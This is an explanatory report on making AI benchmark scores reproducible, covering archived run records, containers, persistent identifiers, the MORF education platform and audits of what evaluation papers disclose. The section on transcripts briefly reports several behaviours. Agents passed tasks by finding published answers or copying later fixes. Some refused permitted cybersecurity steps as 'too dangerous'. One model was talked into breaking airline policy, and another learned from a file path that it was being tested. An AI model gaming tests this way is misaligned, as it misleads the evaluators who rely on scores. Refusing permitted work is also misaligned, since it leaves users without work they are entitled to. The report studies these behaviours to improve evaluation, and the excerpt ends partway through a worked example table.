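# Archived run records for AI benchmarks: can containers and persistent identifiers make published scores reproducible?

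## What a benchmark score depends on, and three ways to reproduce it

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it gets right. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and researchers, customers and regulators use them to compare models. Reproducing a score roughly means getting the same score again, which can be difficult because the score depends on much besides the model.

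Regulators have begun to ask for reproducible evaluations. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commits companies that sign it to making evaluations of their riskiest general-purpose AI (GPAI) models reproducible, which it defines as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. According to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards agency NIST, consistent practices for doing this "are only beginning to emerge".

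An older practice comes from education research, where a group at the universities of Michigan and Pennsylvania presented the MOOC Replication Framework (MORF) in 2018. This platform for experiments on data from massive open online courses archived the software and settings of every experiment under a permanent reference. Gardner, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Enabling End-To-End Machine Learning Replicability*, argued that any field with large, complex data could use the same approach.

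### From a task to a score

GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, is among the simplest benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, has traced the process of producing a GPQA-Diamond score from start to finish.

A program pastes a question and its four options into a template and sends the result to the model. The template varies by library. EleutherAI's evaluation library ends its template with a prompt to think step by step. The template in OpenAI's simple-evals library includes an instruction to end with a line containing the word "Answer" and a letter, and the library also uses different opening instructions (a system prompt) for different models. Default temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each next word, also varies. It is 0 in EleutherAI's library for models behind an API, 0.5 in simple-evals, and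 1 in the code that OpenAI wrote for its gpt-oss models.

The request then goes through an API, which lets one program call another over a network, to whichever company hosts the model. Epoch AI sent the same questions to the same open models through different hosts and got different scores. Some hosts cut answers off before they reached the advertised maximum length. One host did not receive the right reasoning-effort setting from the broker forwarding the requests, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three effort levels.

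A grader searches each answer for the letter and compares it with the key. The score is the average of the 198 marks. Epoch AI got scores between 74% and 80% for one gpt-oss model with different templates and temperatures, and saw variation of that size even when it kept the setup the same.

Evaluating an agent, a model that works through many steps and uses tools, involves more components. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a small coding task in which the agent must repair a login system that lets people in when the password field is empty. The agent has tools for reading files, editing them and running tests, and its environment is a copy of the code on a sealed-off machine. After the agent stops, graders assess the result. Two tests check that the repaired system rejects an empty password and a missing one, another grader checks that the security log recorded the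 blocked attempt, and a second language model can mark the quality of the code against a rubric.

The *harness* is the program around the model that builds its prompts, offers it tools, carries out its actions and decides when to stop. Anthropic calls this an agent harness, or scaffold, and reserves "evaluation harness" for the software that hands out tasks and adds up scores. On a question-and-answer benchmark, one program often does both jobs. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, Epoch AI reports that switching the harness changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

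Each attempt at a task is a *trial*, and one pass through the whole benchmark is a *run*. If a benchmark has 100 tasks and the agent gets three attempts at each, the run has 300 trials. MORF uses "trial" for a whole submitted experiment, which corresponds to a run here. The *configuration* is everything the evaluator sets before the run starts: model, prompts, harness, tools, environment, sampling settings, limits and grader.

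The configuration should also include the rule for combining the marks. Suppose the agent has a 75% chance of success on every attempt. Averaging all the marks gives a score near 75%. Counting a task as solved only if all three attempts succeed gives about 42% (0.75³), and counting it as solved if at least one succeeds gives about 98% (1 − 0.25³). An evaluator could honestly report any of these figures from the same 300 trials, so a score means little without its rule. A *run record* is the archived configuration together with the inputs, outputs and scores of all the trials.

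Much of a configuration is software, and a library update can break a program or change its results. MORF addresses this problem with the *container image*, a stored package of code, libraries and operating-system files from which anyone can start the same software environment again. *MORF* (Gardner, Brooks and colleagues, 2018) compares a running container to a lightweight virtual machine.

There is some evidence that this helps. Belz (2021), in *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML*, collected eight scores for one program that grades language learners' essays. The published score was 0.726 on a scale where 1 is perfect. One researcher ran the original code with the original random seed on a Mac and got 0.680, then ran it in a container using Docker, the same software MORF used, and got 0.722. This is a single case, and an easy one, because the whole essay grader fitted inside the container.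 A commercial language model runs on its provider's machines, so the evaluator's container can hold only the rest of the evaluation setup.

Readers need to find an image before they can use it. A *persistent identifier*, such as the DOI on a journal article, is a reference that an organisation commits to keep pointing to the same object. With a persistent identifier, a paper can cite the exact configuration behind a score as it would cite another paper.

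### What "reproducible" means, and to whom

Researchers have never agreed on terms for repeating each other's work. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes "a bewildering range of closely related terms", many of which conflict. Two sets of definitions matter here.

The first comes from the ACM, a large professional society for computing, which awards badges to papers whose results other people have confirmed. Under ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a result is reproduced when a different team obtains it with the same measurement procedure and measuring system, under the same operating conditions. For computational work, this means the team "can obtain the same result using the author's own artifacts" (code, data and other digital objects). A result is replicated when a different team obtains it with artifacts it developed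 entirely by itself.

The MORF paper defines reproduction as applying the original methods to the original data, and replication as applying them to new data. The US National Academies' *Decoding Science* uses the terms the same way.

These schemes can give the same work opposite names. If a second team writes its own harness from the description in a paper, puts the same 198 questions to the same model and gets a matching score, the ACM would call the result replicated because the code is new. In MORF's terms, the team has reproduced it because the questions are the same. If the team instead runs the original container on new questions, that is replication in MORF's terms but has no obvious name in the ACM's. The ACM also swapped its two terms in 2020, so its labels were the other way round when the MORF papers came out in 2018.

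If a provider changes the model behind an API, a second team that reruns the original code exactly has neither reproduced nor replicated the result. The ACM's "reproduced" requires the same measuring system, which the team no longer has, and "replicated" requires the team to use its own code. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) had this problem in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, when they tried to repeat studies that relied on OpenAI's models. They concluded that changed models fell under neither definition and mostly used the two words interchangeably.

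Belz, who borrows the vocabulary of metrology, the science of measurement, treats the evaluated system as the object being measured, separate from the method and procedure of measuring it. That distinction is fair, but a better archive of the harness still will not reproduce the score of a model that its provider has since altered. Belz's own example of a measured object is an ancient neck ring in the British Museum, which weighed 92 g in 1991 and 87.2 g in 2012. Most of the loss probably came from a conservation treatment in 1991 that removed dirt and corrosion, and better scales will not reproduce the first reading.

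### Re-scoring, re-running and re-applying

Since both words are so slippery, it is clearer to ask what a second person actually does with a run record.

**Re-scoring** recomputes the reported number from stored model outputs, without calling the model again. The record has to preserve every output, the tasks and their answer key, the grader, and the rule for combining marks. *RxScribe Bench* (2026), a test of how well models read Indian outpatient prescriptions, relies on re-scoring throughout. Every number in its results comes from stored scores, and each stored record includes the version of the scoring rules used. When the researchers re-scored one batch, they got exactly the same values.

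Successful re-scoring shows that the published score follows from the outputs. Re-scoring can also expose arithmetic slips, missing tasks and unstated judgement calls. Those judgement calls can affect results. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), researchers audited their own ranking of eight model variants and found that the full ranking did not hold up. Some of their other results depended on undocumented choices, such as how long to wait before counting a slow model as unavailable.

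But re-scoring also reproduces wrong marks. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" because it found a loophole in the booking policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer. Anyone who re-scores that trial will get the same fail.

Re-scoring is also exact only when the grader is an ordinary program. If the grader is a language model, re-scoring means running a model again, with the same problems as any other model run. *CARE-MH* (2026), a study of mental-health benchmarks, got nearly identical results to the published ones with the original grader, GPT-4o. Newer graders shifted the results on almost every metric, even though the data, the prompts and the systems under test stayed the same. The record should therefore hold the grader's outputs as well as those of the model under test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,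 Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the EU, recommends keeping both in its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

**Re-running** means producing new outputs from the same model under the same configuration. The record must preserve the whole configuration in a form that still works, and the model must still exist, unchanged. Evaluators can ensure this themselves with open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, fixed the exact version of such files and of the software that served them. For GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, it recorded the model's name and the time of the run, because a hosted model can change while its name stays the same. Providers offer dated snapshots of models that they say they will not alter, but evaluators have to trust them.

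Even with an unchanged model, new outputs will rarely match the old ones word for word. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of the advice that models give, includes stored responses from which its main statistics "reproduce exactly". The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and did not fix a random seed, so they warn that new responses will differ. A re-run therefore has to try to reproduce the score instead, but scores also vary between runs. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), scores from 23 runs of a single 95-task configuration ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%.

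A re-run that scores close to the original is good evidence that the first score was not due to chance and that the recorded configuration is enough to produce it. A very different score is harder to interpret, because no one can tell from the score alone whether chance, a changed library or a changed model caused the difference. A detailed record then helps mainly by letting someone rule out some of these causes.

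**Re-applying** means using the same configuration on a different model version. The old model may no longer be available, but the rest of the configuration must survive, along with the old score and preferably the outputs behind it. There is no target score, so success means a comparison in which only the model has changed. Neither the ACM nor the MORF paper has a term for this, since neither the code nor the data are new. In Belz's terms, it is measuring a second object with the same instrument.

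How strictly to hold the rest constant is disputed, or at least depends on the purpose of the comparison. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators always to use the same graders and rubrics for both models. It is less strict about prompts and settings, because a model's performance on a prompt that suits it badly is weak evidence of what it can do.

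People who want benchmark scores to be "reproducible across model versions" may therefore want either to check an old score or to compare a new model fairly with an old one. Suppose a developer publishes a score of 70% and a year later replaces the model with one that scores 76%. A sceptic who doubts the 70% has to re-run the old snapshot or, if the developer has withdrawn it, settle for re-scoring the stored outputs. A customer who wonders whether the 76% is real progress needs the new model to be run with the old configuration, because a change of harness alone can move a score by more than six points.

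MORF used container images and DOIs for experiments in which the container held the researcher's whole method and the platform held the data. In an AI evaluation, the central component is the model, which often runs on another company's servers, produces different outputs from one day to the next, and is withdrawn when its successor is released. How much re-scoring, re-running and re-applying can an archive like MORF's still make possible under those conditions?

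## How MORF archived its experiments

Universities that offer online courses hold detailed logs of their students' activity, and privacy rules often stop them from giving those logs to outside researchers. Deleting names is not enough, since students identify themselves in forum posts and an IP address can reveal roughly where someone lives. MORF kept the data on its own platform and had researchers submit their programs instead. Every experiment therefore arrived as a complete package, which made it easy to archive.

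MORF 1.0 could only test if-then rules, such as whether students who say they are taking a course for credit tend to earn a certificate. MORF 2.0, the version in the 2018 papers, accepted almost any program that predicts an outcome from the data and gave experiments DOIs. *Controlled outputs, full data* (Hutt, Baker and colleagues, 2022) presented MORF 2.1, which handles images and records differently.

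### From submission to result

To use MORF 2.0 to predict which students will drop out of a course, a researcher writes code that turns the raw logs into features (numbers such as how many videos a student watched each week), trains a model on them and makes predictions. The code can be in any language that runs on Linux. The researcher packages it in a Docker image and puts the image somewhere the platform can fetch it from, such as a web server.

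Sharing the code alone often fails, though it would be simpler. Gardner and colleagues cite a survey of 613 computer systems papers in which the published code did not build or run in 20% of cases.

To start the job, the researcher submits a *configuration file*, which contains some details of the job and the addresses of the image and the controller script. This file holds only a small part of the configuration in the sense used here, because most of the settings are inside the image.

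The *controller script* lists the steps of the experiment in order. In the five-line example that Gardner and colleagues print, two lines extract features, one from the training sessions and one from a session held back for testing (a session is one offering of a course). The other three train the model, test it and evaluate the predictions. The training function also determines how the data are divided among models. `train_session()` fits one model per session, `train_course()` fits one per course, and `train_all()` fits a single model to all the data. A reader can therefore see the broad design of the experiment without opening the image.

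The platform then fetches the image, checks it and starts it repeatedly. According to documentation from the Educational Technology Collective, the Michigan lab behind MORF, the platform attaches the raw data to the image as a folder called `/input/` and specifies whether the image should extract, train or test. It evaluates the predictions with built-in measures. It can also process many courses in parallel without the researcher having to program this.

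MORF does all this in a sandbox with restricted network access, using complete records that the researcher never sees. Gardner and colleagues call this "execute-against" access. The platform returns only a summary, which for a prediction experiment is eight measures of accuracy for each course or session. Researchers can write their code without seeing the data because companies such as Coursera publish the format of their data exports.

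Debugging is much harder under these conditions. Error messages often contain some of the data that caused them, so MORF at first showed users little more than the type of error. Baker and Hutt (2025), in *MORF: A Post-Mortem*, report that staff later read the full messages and passed on what was safe to share. That did not help much, because a user with several bugs had to email the team and wait for a reply about each one.

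### What MORF kept, and where

| Item | Where it went | How others could get at it |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration file and controller script | Zenodo, an open repository for research files | Through a DOI |
| Docker image | Docker Hub, a public library of images, after a run without errors | By its name on Docker Hub |
| Course data | Stayed on the platform | Only by sending a program to run on it |
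| Extracted features, trained models and predictions | Stayed on the platform | Trusted users could get access |
| Measures of accuracy | Sent to the researcher | In whatever the researcher published |

In their abstract, Gardner and colleagues write that every experimental artifact gets a DOI, but their fuller description mentions DOIs only for configuration files and controller scripts. The image, which holds nearly all of the method, got a name on Docker Hub. For the dropout experiment described below, the name is `themorf/morf-public:fy2015-replication`, and a single command was supposed to download it to any computer with Docker installed. The part after the colon is a tag, which is a weaker reference than a DOI because the owner can move it to a different image. (The other 2018 paper gives the location as Docker Cloud, which Docker (2018) merged into Docker Hub that December.)

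The DOI leads to the configuration file, which gives the address of the image. But the researcher submitted the address of the original upload, which may have been on a personal web server, and MORF copied the image to Docker Hub only after the run. Unless someone also added the Docker Hub name to the archived file, the permanent DOI leads to an ordinary link that could break.

The controller script also depends on software outside the image. Its five lines call MORF functions, so it does nothing without a working copy of the platform. Most of the platform's code is open source, and another university could in principle install it, but the code is getting old. According to piwheels' *morf-api* page, the package that researchers use to write and submit these scripts had its last release in February 2019. The Educational Technology Collective's *Getting Started* guide recommends running it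 with Python 3.6, released in 2016.

The DOI and the image made the method public, so an outsider could read the code, change it and try it on other course data in the same format. But outsiders could reproduce a published score only on the platform. Re-scoring requires the predictions and the record of who dropped out, and both stayed there. To re-run an analysis on the platform, a researcher needed a data use agreement between their institution and the Educational Technology Collective. Developers who keep their benchmark questions secret face much the same trade-off between keeping data private and letting others reproduce their scores.

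Even on MORF, a container does not by itself make a run repeat exactly. Training a neural network normally involves random numbers, which will be the same in each run only if the code in the container fixes the random seed. Gardner and colleagues list seeds among the reasons machine learning results fail to reproduce, so the platform paper's claim that containers "ensure complete reproducibility" is too strong.

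### Repeating a dropout study on 45 courses

To demonstrate the platform, Gardner and colleagues repeated a 2015 study by Fei and Yeung that used data from a single course to compare six models for predicting dropout. Each model received seven weekly measures of a student's activity, such as lecture videos viewed, quizzes attempted and forum posts, and predicted whether the student would still be active in the final week. Fei and Yeung concluded that a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network designed for sequences, beat the other methods "by a large margin".

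The evidence for this was limited. Six models make 15 pairs, so five weeks gave 75 possible comparisons, all on one course. Each model had only one figure per week, so nobody could tell how much the results would vary from course to course.

Gardner and colleagues ran the comparison on 45 courses. They left out one type of model because they found no open-source version that could make predictions. The LSTM had the lowest average performance of the models tested in weeks 4 and 5. All the models did worse than in the original study, especially in later weeks. Their 95% confidence intervals overlapped in most cases, so Gardner and colleagues concluded that the differences were not significant. Overlap is a rough test, because every model ran on the same courses and a course-by-course comparison might still find a difference. But a large margin is unlikely with so much overlap.

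Some of the drop in performance probably came from a change in how the models were tested. Fei and Yeung had used cross-validation, splitting the students in their course into five parts and testing on each part after training on the other four. Their models were therefore trained and tested on students who took the course at the same time, whereas a real warning system has to work on next year's students. MORF's default test is harder because it trains on earlier sessions of a course and tests on the last one.

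MORF let the researchers run both designs with the same models on the same courses. In a 2019 follow-up, *Modeling and Experimental Design for MOOC Dropout Prediction*, Gardner, Yang and colleagues measured the difference in AUC. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random student who drops out as more at risk than a random student who stays, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Cross-validation inflated the AUC by roughly 0 to 0.05. The top of that range was larger than the differences between models in the original study, so the choice of test could matter more than the choice of model. Preserved configurations are useful for comparisons like this, which work only if everything except the test stays the same.

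The original study had no such record. Fei and Yeung had not reported how they chose the LSTM's hyperparameters, the settings that a researcher fixes before training. They had also left out some of the values, including the batch size (how many examples the network processes before each update). They helped with the replication about three years after their paper came out, but they had never recorded the missing values and no longer had the code.

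Gardner and colleagues could therefore test only a reconstruction of the original LSTM. They suspected that the original had overfitted, learning quirks of its one course that did not carry over to others. In the follow-up, they trained 3,240 models to make the week 4 predictions, using 36 versions of the LSTM and 36 of a simpler recurrent network on each of the 45 courses. Batch normalization, which rescales the data during training, clearly improved the LSTM. The best LSTM and the best simpler network performed about equally well, with average AUCs of 0.726 and 0.728.

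So the LSTM's last place in the first replication seems at least partly due to its settings. But none of the 72 versions matched the performance that Fei and Yeung had published, and the large margin did not reappear. Without the original code and hyperparameters, it is impossible to tell how much of the gap came from the single course, from cross-validation or from settings that the replicators had to choose.

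The papers on the replication also leave unclear which test produced one of its findings. In the 2018 paper, the LSTM's poor result in weeks 4 and 5 appears to come from the test on future sessions. The 2019 paper reports the same finding, in nearly the same words, for the cross-validation run, and its text and caption contradict each other about which graph shows which run. The finding may well hold for both. The 2018 abstract mentions a DOI for the configuration of every run, which should settle this kind of question, but neither paper prints a DOI beside its results. Both refer readers to code repositories instead.

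### MORF after 2018

Baker and Hutt report that many users did not know how to build a Docker image, which made it hard for them to run analyses on MORF. MORF 2.1 builds the image for them. Users send their code and instructions for setting up the environment, with templates available for Python and R. The platform then runs the code in an isolated container, emails back the permitted results and stores the intermediate outputs privately.

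Hutt and colleagues do not mention a Zenodo deposit, a DOI or a public copy of the image. Their paper is mainly about privacy, so the archiving may have continued without being mentioned. Still, readers of a study done on MORF 2.1 cannot assume that a citable record of it exists. The new design also makes it more important to keep the finished image, because following the same instructions a few years later may install newer libraries.

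The changes did not bring in many users. Baker and Hutt write that researchers outside its home universities barely used MORF, and that every published project involved someone with a link to Pennsylvania or Michigan. They blame Docker, the slow debugging and the restricted outputs, but they also suspect demand was low because education researchers could easily download other data. Few outsiders tried to build on the archived experiments, so there is little evidence of how well the archive worked for people who had not helped create it.

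It is unclear whether anyone can still retrieve the 2018 experiment. The Educational Technology Collective's GitHub page still listed the code for the Fei and Yeung replication in early 2026, but the image may no longer be on Docker Hub and the DOIs may no longer work. The paper prints no DOI for a reader to check.

The image and the DOIs would not be enough to repeat the experiment without the course data. Michigan and the University of Edinburgh have since left MORF, and only Pennsylvania remains active. The replication used 45 courses that had each run at least twice. In 2022, Hutt and colleagues counted only 27 such courses in Pennsylvania's data from 2012 to 2015, so the others presumably came from Michigan. If so, the remaining platform can no longer repeat the whole experiment. Baker and Hutt expect what is left of MORF to merge into SafeInsights, a larger project for research on private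 education data.

### A model trained inside the pipeline

Despite these problems, the dropout experiment was well suited to archiving. The code in the image trained the LSTM from scratch on the course data, and the model had only 2,261 trainable parameters. Anyone with the image, the script and the data could train it again, with some variation from randomness, and the platform also kept the trained copy. The universities controlled the data, which turned out to be a weakness, but no outside company owned any essential part of the experiment. If a second run had given a different result, the people running the platform could have inspected every component to find out why.

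Jobs in the MORF 2.1 sandbox cannot connect to the internet and can reach only the course database. This restriction is meant to stop student data from leaking, but it also prevents experiments from relying on outside services. Any experiment that finishes must therefore have used only what was in the container or on the platform.

For the same reason, most evaluations of commercial AI models could not run on MORF. A program that sends benchmark questions to a hosted model such as GPT-5.4 needs an outside connection for every trial. MORF could store the trained LSTM as a file, but it could not store a hosted model, which stays with its provider.

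Open-weight models are closer to MORF's case, because an evaluator can store their files with the container image and run them without an outside connection. For a hosted model, the nearest substitute is to keep all of its outputs. MORF also kept its predictions, but it could have regenerated them from the trained model and the data. No evaluator can do that with a hosted model once its provider has withdrawn it.

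## What the record of an AI evaluation run must contain

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores differed by about ten points for what looked like the same model. Moghadasi and Ghaderi spent an afternoon on the reports and the benchmark's code but could not work out which score to cite. The two teams had used different harnesses, one of them the official one, but its version tag had since moved, so it was hard to tell which version had produced the score.

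A record that could settle such a question needs many more fields than MORF's short configuration file had.

### The fields, and what goes wrong without them

A record must first give the benchmark version and list the tasks in the run. The full SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks, and running an agent on all of them can cost thousands of dollars per model, so evaluators have good reason to use fewer. Without the list, a reader may unknowingly compare a score on a subset with a score on the whole benchmark.

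The grader needs its own version number in the record. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a scoring bug in HCAST, a benchmark from the research group METR, that led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anyone who compares scores from before and after such a bug is fixed will see an improvement that did not come from the model.

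The record should give the harness's exact commit (a saved state of the code with its own identifier) or release number. *HEPTABENCH* (Menzo, Roman and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on eight physics calculations with and without specialised tools. The model fully solved 63 of 80 trials with the tools and 6 of 80 without them. The two sets of trials also used adjacent versions of the harness, Claude Code, and only the set with the tools included instructions to use them. The version change probably explains little of the large gain, but the instructions may have contributed. Readers can consider these explanations only because the researchers recorded both differences.

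The record must contain every prompt word for word, including any text the harness adds that the user doesn't see. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) asked six models about the US midterm elections and sometimes inserted a hidden one-sentence "memory" that the user liked a certain publisher. With the same questions and search results, that publisher appeared among the first three cited sources 33 to 39 percentage points more often when the memory was present.

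The list of tools should include their descriptions and versions. In preliminary runs by Menzo and colleagues, GPT models in OpenAI's Codex harness never called the physics tools until the system prompt included an instruction to prefer them, a change that the tool names alone would not explain.

Stopping rules limit an agent's steps, tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) or time. Kirgis and colleagues cite cybersecurity agents whose performance kept rising as their token use grew by several orders of magnitude. If the record omits the limit, a reader cannot tell whether a low score reflects the model's ability or the limit set by the evaluator.

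The record needs the environment image's *digest*, a fingerprint computed from the image's contents that changes if any part of the image changes. A tag is not enough because it can be moved to a different image. The recipe for building the image is not enough either. MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine learning tasks, publishes a recipe and a build command, but Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out that the digest will vary from build to build.

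For a hosted model, the record needs four fields: the name the evaluator requested, the name the provider reported back, the endpoint (the address that received the requests) and the date. If the requested name does not identify the exact model, the reported name may identify a dated snapshot, and a reader can check the date against the provider's announcements. The endpoint matters because, besides the faults that Epoch AI found, hosts of the same model can differ in the instructions they add and in how they handle long inputs.

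The record should include the sampling settings, such as temperature, reasoning effort and maximum output length, and either the random seed or a note that the provider offers none. If the evaluator leaves a setting out of the request, the provider's default applies, and the record should include that too. For an open-weight model, the record should also contain the name and version of the software that ran it.

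Unreported retries can inflate a score. If an agent has a 60% chance of solving a task and the harness retries each failure once, its expected score rises to 84% (1 − 0.4²). Restarting a trial after a server crash is more defensible, but the record should include how many trials were restarted and why.

The record must include the tokens, time and money the run used, because without these figures readers cannot tell whether a score came from one attempt per task or from the best of a thousand.

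Finally, the record needs the full transcript, final output and score of every trial, linked by an identifier. For *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems*, Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak (2026) had scores for two agent systems on 100 prompts, and a second, more detailed dataset on 23 of them. The outcomes differed between the datasets on 8 of the 23 prompts for one system and on 10 for the other. The scores in the first dataset were not linked to the executions that produced them, so the researchers could not tell whether the differences came from new executions, a changed environment or re-scoring.

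### What twelve benchmark papers disclosed

In May 2026, Moghadasi and Ghaderi published an audit of how much of this information papers provide. They covered eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks, such as SWE-bench and WebArena, and four that introduced static benchmarks, such as MMLU, in which a model simply answers questions or writes short programs. Each paper, read together with its public code repository, received 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (disclosed) in five fields:

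- **Benchmark identity:** version, subset and grader.
- **Harness specification:** harness version, system prompt, tools, stopping rule and environment image.
- **Inference settings:** model, sampling settings, number of attempts and date.
- **Cost reporting:** tokens, time or money.
- **Failure breakdown:** how many trials failed for each kind of reason.

A paper's score is the plain average of the fields that apply to it. The harness field does not apply to static benchmarks.

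The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the static papers 0.66. None of the eight agent papers gave a digest for its environment image or any figure for the cost of running the models. SWE-bench scored 0.20, with half marks for identity and inference settings and zero for the rest.

A single auditor scored all the papers in one pass. Moghadasi and Ghaderi think a second auditor could reasonably change two or three marks. Changing one mark by half a point shifts the agent average by only about 0.01, so the average would stay low.

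The comparison between the two groups is less reliable because the auditor applied the rules unevenly. MBPP, a static benchmark, got full marks for cost because its paper reported the computing used for training, but SWE-bench got zero even though its paper reported this too. In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's own scores, the harness field raises the agent average, which would fall to 0.36 without it, although they suggest that the field lowers it. Most of the gap between the groups comes from cost, benchmark identity and failure breakdowns.

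The audit covers only papers that introduced benchmarks, and later papers that report scores on them may disclose more. But a larger audit, *ReproEvalCard* (Pattnayak and Bhatia, 2026), suggests that the problem is wider. It covered 55 papers from 2022 to 2025 on systems that combine language models with tools, document search or chains of prompts. Of these papers, 75% omitted seeds, numbers of runs and other controls on randomness, and 61% omitted intermediate transcripts. Two annotators coded the papers independently and agreed well, but they counted unclear cases as missing, which may make the rates somewhat high.

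Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements. They therefore recommend that harnesses write the record automatically, and provide small patches that add this feature to two open-source harnesses.

### What existing formats capture

Several tools already save much of this information. HEPTABench, the framework that Menzo and colleagues built for physics, keeps one manifest for the run and a record for each trial. TRACE, the software behind Hagar's election experiment, logs how an agent behaves when one part of its harness changes. Inspect is a general evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

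*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) describes a shared schema (a fixed set of fields) and a public collection of results from many evaluators. The EvalEval Coalition, a group working on how people report evaluations, launched the project in February 2026.

| Format | Transcripts | Model | Environment | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEPTABench | Yes, with submitted files and the evidence for each mark | Name requested, and name reported where available | Versions of tools and outside programs | Tokens, time and money, where available |
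| TRACE | Yes, with the exact request sent to the provider | Names requested and reported | Changes to files in the workspace | Not mentioned |
| Inspect | Yes, with the target answer and score | Name of the model | Version of the code; a separate file configures the container | Tokens |
| Every Eval Ever 0.2.0 | Optional, in a separate file | One identifier | Optional name of a configuration file | No dedicated field |
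| Moghadasi and Ghaderi's manifest | No | Name requested | Image digest | Tokens, time and money |

TRACE gives the closest view of what the model received. It stores the complete text the harness assembled before each call and the request the harness then sent. It also stops the harness from automatically loading instruction files from the researcher's computer, which could otherwise enter the experiment unnoticed.

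HEPTABench is particularly good for re-scoring because it records crashes and other technical failures separately from marks and keeps the credit for each part of a task. In a second experiment, on a calculation of what a particle detector could find, Menzo and colleagues used these records to try different weightings without calling a model again. The specialised tools raised the average score of all four systems under the original weights, but when only two of the measurements counted, GPT-5.6 did slightly better without the tools (0.836 against 0.808).

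Only Moghadasi and Ghaderi's manifest has a dedicated field for an image digest, and it has no transcripts. Inspect comes close to recording both. According to UK AISI, its logs contain the input, output, target and score of every sample, and according to UK AISI's *Log Viewer* page, users can also see the version of the code. But the container's settings are in a file stored beside the task, so an evaluator who wants to preserve the environment should save the finished image and its digest with the log. Exporting the log as plain JSON, a common text format, is also worthwhile because UK AISI advises reading its log files through Inspect's own software, which may be hard to install years later.

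Every Eval Ever requires much less. Version 0.2.0 requires the record's creation date but not the temperature, the prompt or even the date of the evaluation. This makes sense for a collection that also includes old leaderboard results, because strict rules would exclude most of them. But a file can meet the schema's requirements and still contain far too little information for anyone to re-run the evaluation. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's validator has a similar limitation. It checks only that the required fields are present and have the right type, so it would accept a temperature of 999.

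### What transcripts reveal

Even a perfect record of the configuration and a pass or fail for every trial don't show how the agent got its result. Some agents have passed by finding published answers online, or by copying a fix from the later history of the code they were supposed to repair. Others have failed because a tool was missing. Pass or fail marks don't distinguish these cases from honest successes and real failures, so Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators have to analyse the logs.

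They tested this on τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent has to serve a simulated airline customer, look up bookings and follow company policy. Their score, pass^5, is the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all five attempts. They first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which the more capable agents did worse than the less capable ones. They then gave two language models the prompts, transcripts and expected answers, and asked whether each result should have passed. Finally, they checked every task by hand.

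Half of the 50 tasks were flawed. Nine had an expected answer that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these 25 tasks raised the average score of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%.

These averages imply that agents scored under 2% on the flawed tasks, which made up half of the benchmark. But the search began with tasks that agents failed, so it was better suited to finding flaws that lower scores than flaws that raise them.

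The transcripts also showed differences between models with similar scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo did about equally well on pass^5, but simulated customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to break the policy roughly four times as often, which would matter to an airline choosing between them.

Refusals are another hidden cause of low scores. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) examines unexpectedly poor results on Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges. In several transcripts, the agent refused to carry out key steps, often calling them too dangerous, or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed many of the refusals because models phrased them differently. An evaluator who had kept only those search results, or only the scores, could not have searched for the rest later.

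For this kind of analysis, the transcript has to include tool outputs and error messages as well as the model's words. Dubois and colleagues mention AgentHarm, a test of whether agents will carry out harmful requests, in which error messages showed the model a file path containing the word "benchmark". Researchers discovered only later that the path had revealed to the model that it was being tested. Kirgis and colleagues would also log the grader's input, instructions and decision, because grading errors are a common cause of misleading scores.

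Nobody can read thousands of long transcripts, so researchers use language models to search them, but those models make mistakes too. Kirgis and colleagues argue that spotting a particular behaviour in a transcript is much easier than completing the task, and they recommend checking a sample of the models' labels by hand. That seems right for obvious behaviours such as a refusal or a copied answer. Judging whether an agent was trying to deceive its evaluators is much harder, and providers do not always release the model's reasoning.

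### A worked record

Suppose a team tests an invented hosted model, Model M, on FixBench, an invented benchmark of 500 coding tasks. The agent attempts each task three times and passes 948 of the 1,500 trials, for a score of 63.2%.

In the table, "evaluator" means the team set the value or logged it with its own software. "Provider" means the team relies on what the provider reported, and "unknown" means the team could not determine the value.

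| Field | Entry | Source | For re-scoring | For re-running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | FixBench 1.2, all 500 tasks, with task identifiers | Evaluator | Needed | Needed |
| Grader | Test files at commit `4be17c2` | Evaluator | Needed | Needed |
| Scoring rule | Average of 1,500 marks; a trial that crashes twice fails | Evaluator | Needed | Needed |
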